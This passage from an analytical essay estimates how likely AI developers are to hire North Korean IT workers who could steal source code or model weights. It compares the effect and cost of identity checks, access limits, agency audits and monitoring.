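The calculation treats each placement as independent, but North Korean workers often arrive together. In British Columbia, one suspected worker recommended three others. If workers always came in groups of four, an average of 0.4 workers a year would mean one group every ten years. The chance of hiring any in a given year would fall from 33% to about 10%, but a developer that hired any would have four, who could vouch for one another and approve one another's code changes.

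### Adding contractors

Contractors need a separate calculation because a staffing agency chooses them from applicants the developer never sees. The developer can multiply the number of agency workers it takes on each year by the share who are likely to be North Korean workers. If 300 start each year and one in 500 is North Korean, they add 0.6 expected placements a year to the 0.4 from direct hiring. The developer would then average one placement a year and have a 63% chance of at least one.

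Agency workers may have narrower access than employees. If 30% of the North Koreans among them can reach source code and half of those take it, they add 0.09 thefts a year, bringing the total to 0.21. The chance of losing code in a year then rises from 11% to 19%. If only 1% can reach the weights, and each has the same 2% chance of taking them, the risk to the weights rises only from 0.04% to 0.05%.

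An average of one in 500 is misleading if most agencies supply no North Korean workers and one supplies several. If McKenzie is right about the staffing agency MageHire, it is one that supplies several. A developer that uses ten agencies would do better to estimate the share of North Korean workers at each, starting with agencies that are new, small or unwilling to explain how they check identities. Conant and Tilley add that consultancies often embed their staff with several clients, so a North Korean worker at a consultancy can gain access to companies that never interviewed that worker.

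### Correcting for cases recorded as something else

A developer may also try to estimate placements from its own records. The records will be too low if it has dismissed North Korean workers for poor performance or a second job, so it has to correct for that:

*True placements = labelled cases ÷ (share detected × share labelled correctly)*

A case counts as detected if the employer noticed something wrong and acted on it, and as labelled correctly if the employer also recorded it as North Korean. If a developer detects half of its placements and labels half of those correctly, it labels a quarter of all placements, so each labelled case represents four. One labelled case in five years would mean about four placements, or 0.8 a year. The developer should first remove any cases it wrongly labelled as North Korean, because each would be counted as four placements.

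Most developers presumably have no labelled cases, but it would be rash to conclude that they have had no placements. They can instead estimate an upper bound from five years without a labelled case. If the average were three labelled cases in five years, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−3), or about 5%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about three labelled cases in five years, or 0.6 a year. Dividing by 0.25 gives an upper bound of 2.4 placements a year.

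That bound is six times the 0.4 in the original example and more than twice the total with contractors. A developer that hired an average of 0.4 North Korean workers a year would hire two in five years on average, but would still have a 61% chance of recording no North Korean case in that time. A clean record is therefore weak evidence, and it is even weaker if detection is worse than supposed. With a product of 0.05, the upper bound rises to 12 a year.

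The calculation also assumes that the developer hired at a steady pace for five years. If a company hired most of its staff in the past eighteen months, its clean record is based on much less history, and some of its recent hires may be North Korean workers whom nobody has had time to notice.

A developer could replace the guessed 0.25 with evidence by re-examining a random sample of its past dismissals of remote workers, including contracts it ended early. Someone not involved in the original decision would check each file for the signs investigators use, such as an unexpected delivery address or a different face in the interview recording. The sample has to be random because the developer couldn't estimate the total from a selection of the strangest files, even though that selection would uncover more cases per hour.

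The sample also has to be fairly large. Suppose the developer dismissed 300 remote workers in five years. If reviewers checked 60 files and found nothing, as many as 13 of the 300 could still be North Korean workers, or 2.6 a year, which is no improvement on the bound from silence alone. If they checked 150 and found nothing, the upper bound would fall to four, or 0.8 a year. Finding two cases in the 150 would suggest about four in all and show that the company had mislabelled both.

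These numbers are correct only if the reviewers recognise every case in the files they open, and they won't if HR has deleted the interview recordings or IT has wiped the laptop. The review also misses people who resigned, disappeared or still work there, so its estimate covers only dismissals. Even so, the review would take an investigator only a few weeks, and no AI developer is known to have published such an estimate.

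### Do the workers want wages or weights?

This concern may seem excessive, because the workers mostly want a salary. Sophos calls a salary their primary objective. The team that Nisos investigated avoided cybersecurity roles, where colleagues might have exposed it. Conant and Tilley's judgement that the workers apply to AI companies opportunistically is also consistent with a financial motive. A worker who brings in $10,000 a month from an AI developer has a good reason not to copy the model weights, because doing so could end the job.

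This objection is a good reason to think a worker is unlikely to take the weights, so the example puts that chance at 2%. It isn't a reason to expect fewer placements, because someone who wants a salary applies as eagerly as a spy. It also doesn't much lower the risk to source code, which developers handle every day and North Korean workers have often copied.

Motives also differ between teams. Sophos found that other North Korean workers began targeting cybersecurity jobs in 2025, whereas the Nisos team avoided them. Flare found that workers had apparently singled out several large US defence contractors, and that some applicants reached fingerprinting or the final stages of hiring at major defence and telecoms companies. This is only weak evidence of spying, since defence contractors also advertise many well-paid software jobs. But a team interested only in easy wages would normally avoid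 an employer that takes fingerprints.

Someone who wants money could still decide to steal weights, either to sell them or to demand a ransom. Selling requires a buyer who can run the model and is willing to deal with a thief, and no public case describes a North Korean IT worker making such a sale. Ransom is simpler because the worker doesn't need to understand the weights or own any AI chips, as long as the developer fears publication. North Korean workers have already used stolen source code this way, typically after losing the job, when they no longer have a salary to protect. The earliest known demands were small, but a dismissed worker who held a frontier model's weights would have far more leverage.

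A worker could also **hand over their access** to a more capable team. CrowdStrike has reported such handovers, though Verizon couldn't confirm them. Conant and Tilley expect North Korea's espionage and ransomware units to see hiring as a way into companies, and mention "early indications" that these units already do. They don't describe the cases, so their claim is mostly a forecast.

The possibility of a handover exposes a weakness in the formula, which uses the same chance of taking the weights whoever has access. A manager who learns that a worker can reach a frontier model's weights might treat that worker quite differently from one who fixes the company website. A 2% chance may therefore be reasonable for an average placement but much too low for the few that reach the weights. If the chance of taking them, given access, were 20%, the yearly risk from direct hires would be 0.4%. At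 50%, it would be 1%. Neither figure is high, but both are large for an event that could give a hostile state a dangerous model.

The evidence suggests that wages are the usual motive, so a developer should expect most placements to end without anyone touching the weights. But it shouldn't assume the motive will stay the same after the worker gets access or loses the job.

### What each control changes

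Each of the main precautions reduces a different part of the estimate. The table applies them to the example with contractors included, where the chance of losing source code in a year is 19%. The size of each effect is a guess because nobody has published a test of these precautions against North Korean workers.

| Control | What it reduces | Assumed effect | Chance of code theft in a year | Who bears the cost |
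|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-person identity checks | Chance that an application leads to a hire | Halves direct placements | 14% | Applicants who live far away or find travel difficult |
| Limited early access | Chance of access | Cuts access by two-thirds | 7% | Every new employee, who has to wait or ask |
| Agency audits | Share of contractors who are North Korean | Halves contractor placements | 15% | Contractors and small agencies |
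| Monitoring | Chance of taking the asset | Cuts it from 50% to 30% | 12% | All staff, in lost privacy |
| All four | | | 2% | |

The combined figure is probably optimistic. It depends on each control working equally well on workers who have beaten the others, but a team that can supply a convincing stand-in for an identity check is likely to be better than average at beating the other controls too.

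Limiting early access has the largest effect here, partly because it covers both employees and contractors. It also works on people who use their real identities. Anthropic warned in its filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join, and a passport check would not catch those employees.

Material's findings suggest that many companies could start by restricting access to files they have left open. Material examined the files of four organisations where a suspected persona had reached onboarding in the previous 30 days. At one of them, about 400,000 files contained Social Security numbers, and anybody with a company account or the right link could open 68% of these. A new employee in any role would only have had to log in, so the chance of access to those files was close to 100% on the first day.

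Source code was better protected. One company had about 15 million source-code files that almost nobody but their owners could open. Another had about 14 million, of which roughly 1,900 were readable by anyone with the web address. A developer would want to know what those 1,900 files contained. The fourth and smallest organisation also had files containing private cryptographic keys, which can give whoever reads them access to other systems. An AI developer could run the same inventory on its training code, stored credentials and copies of the weights, using an account with a new employee's permissions.

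Restricting access makes it harder for honest employees to do their work. A new researcher who has to ask permission to read each repository will be slower and may leave for a less strict competitor. A developer can reduce this problem by opening ordinary code early while keeping the weights behind a separate approval, preferably from two people. File permissions also don't protect what is said in meetings. Recorded Future found that North Korean workers who got jobs recorded internal meetings, so a new employee who can't open the training code may still hear colleagues explain how it works.

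**In-person checks** reduce the chance of hiring a North Korean IT worker only if the person who turns up is the one who will do the job. A facilitator can collect a laptop or give fingerprints, so a single visit is less useful than a first week in the office or occasional meetings with the manager. The Record quotes Jeff Lunglhofer, chief information security officer at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, describing a "very detailed vetting process" that the company built with adversaries like North Korea in mind and applies to all candidates.

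Checking everyone is fairer than picking out people who seem foreign, but it takes a lot of time. If the developer hires 400 remote employees a year and each loses one day to travel, the checks take 400 days to avoid 0.2 placements, or 2,000 days per placement avoided. That may be reasonable for staff who will work near the weights, but it is hard to justify for someone who maintains the careers page. Disabled applicants and people caring for relatives may not be able to travel at all. An identity specialist interviewed by Fortune warned that the last thing a company should do is add friction for legitimate candidates.

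**Agency audits** lower the share of North Koreans among contractors. Conant and Tilley recommend that companies require the same identity checks, monitoring and access controls from suppliers as they use for their own employees. Reading an agency's paperwork would not expose an agency that is part of the scheme, since it can falsify the documents. The developer has to meet some of the workers itself, compare them with their identity documents, and ask the agency's former clients why they left. Honest contractors then have to prove their identity twice, and a small agency may lose the work because it can't afford the process.

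Monitoring can catch someone before they finish copying a repository, and may deter others who know about it. It also raises the share of placements that the developer detects. Recorded cases may therefore rise in the first year even as thefts fall, so executives should not take that rise alone as evidence that the new system has failed.

Monitoring is also useful against data theft by ordinary employees. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites a DTEX finding that 15% of departing employees stole sensitive intellectual property. If that rate held at a developer where 200 people leave each year, about 30 of them would steal something, compared with 0.21 expected thefts of code by North Korean workers. DTEX sells monitoring software and may define theft broadly, but the gap is large enough that a developer could justify watching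 for bulk copying because of ordinary employee theft alone.

Constant surveillance of people's behaviour is harder to defend. Gelman and colleagues describe how the clothing chain H&M recorded German employees' health and family problems, for which a regulator fined it about €35 million. In the United States the rules vary by state. A law that Maine enacted in 2026 requires employers to tell staff what they monitor and to disclose the practice in job interviews. It also limits surveillance inside employees' homes, where remote staff work. Logging access to the weights raises far fewer of these problems than turning on a laptop's camera to check who is typing.

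More monitoring can also make detection worse. Gelman and colleagues warn that excessive alerts may hide the ones that matter. If a system raises 1,000 alerts a year and one of them concerns a North Korean worker, analysts who have learned to close alerts quickly will probably close that one too.
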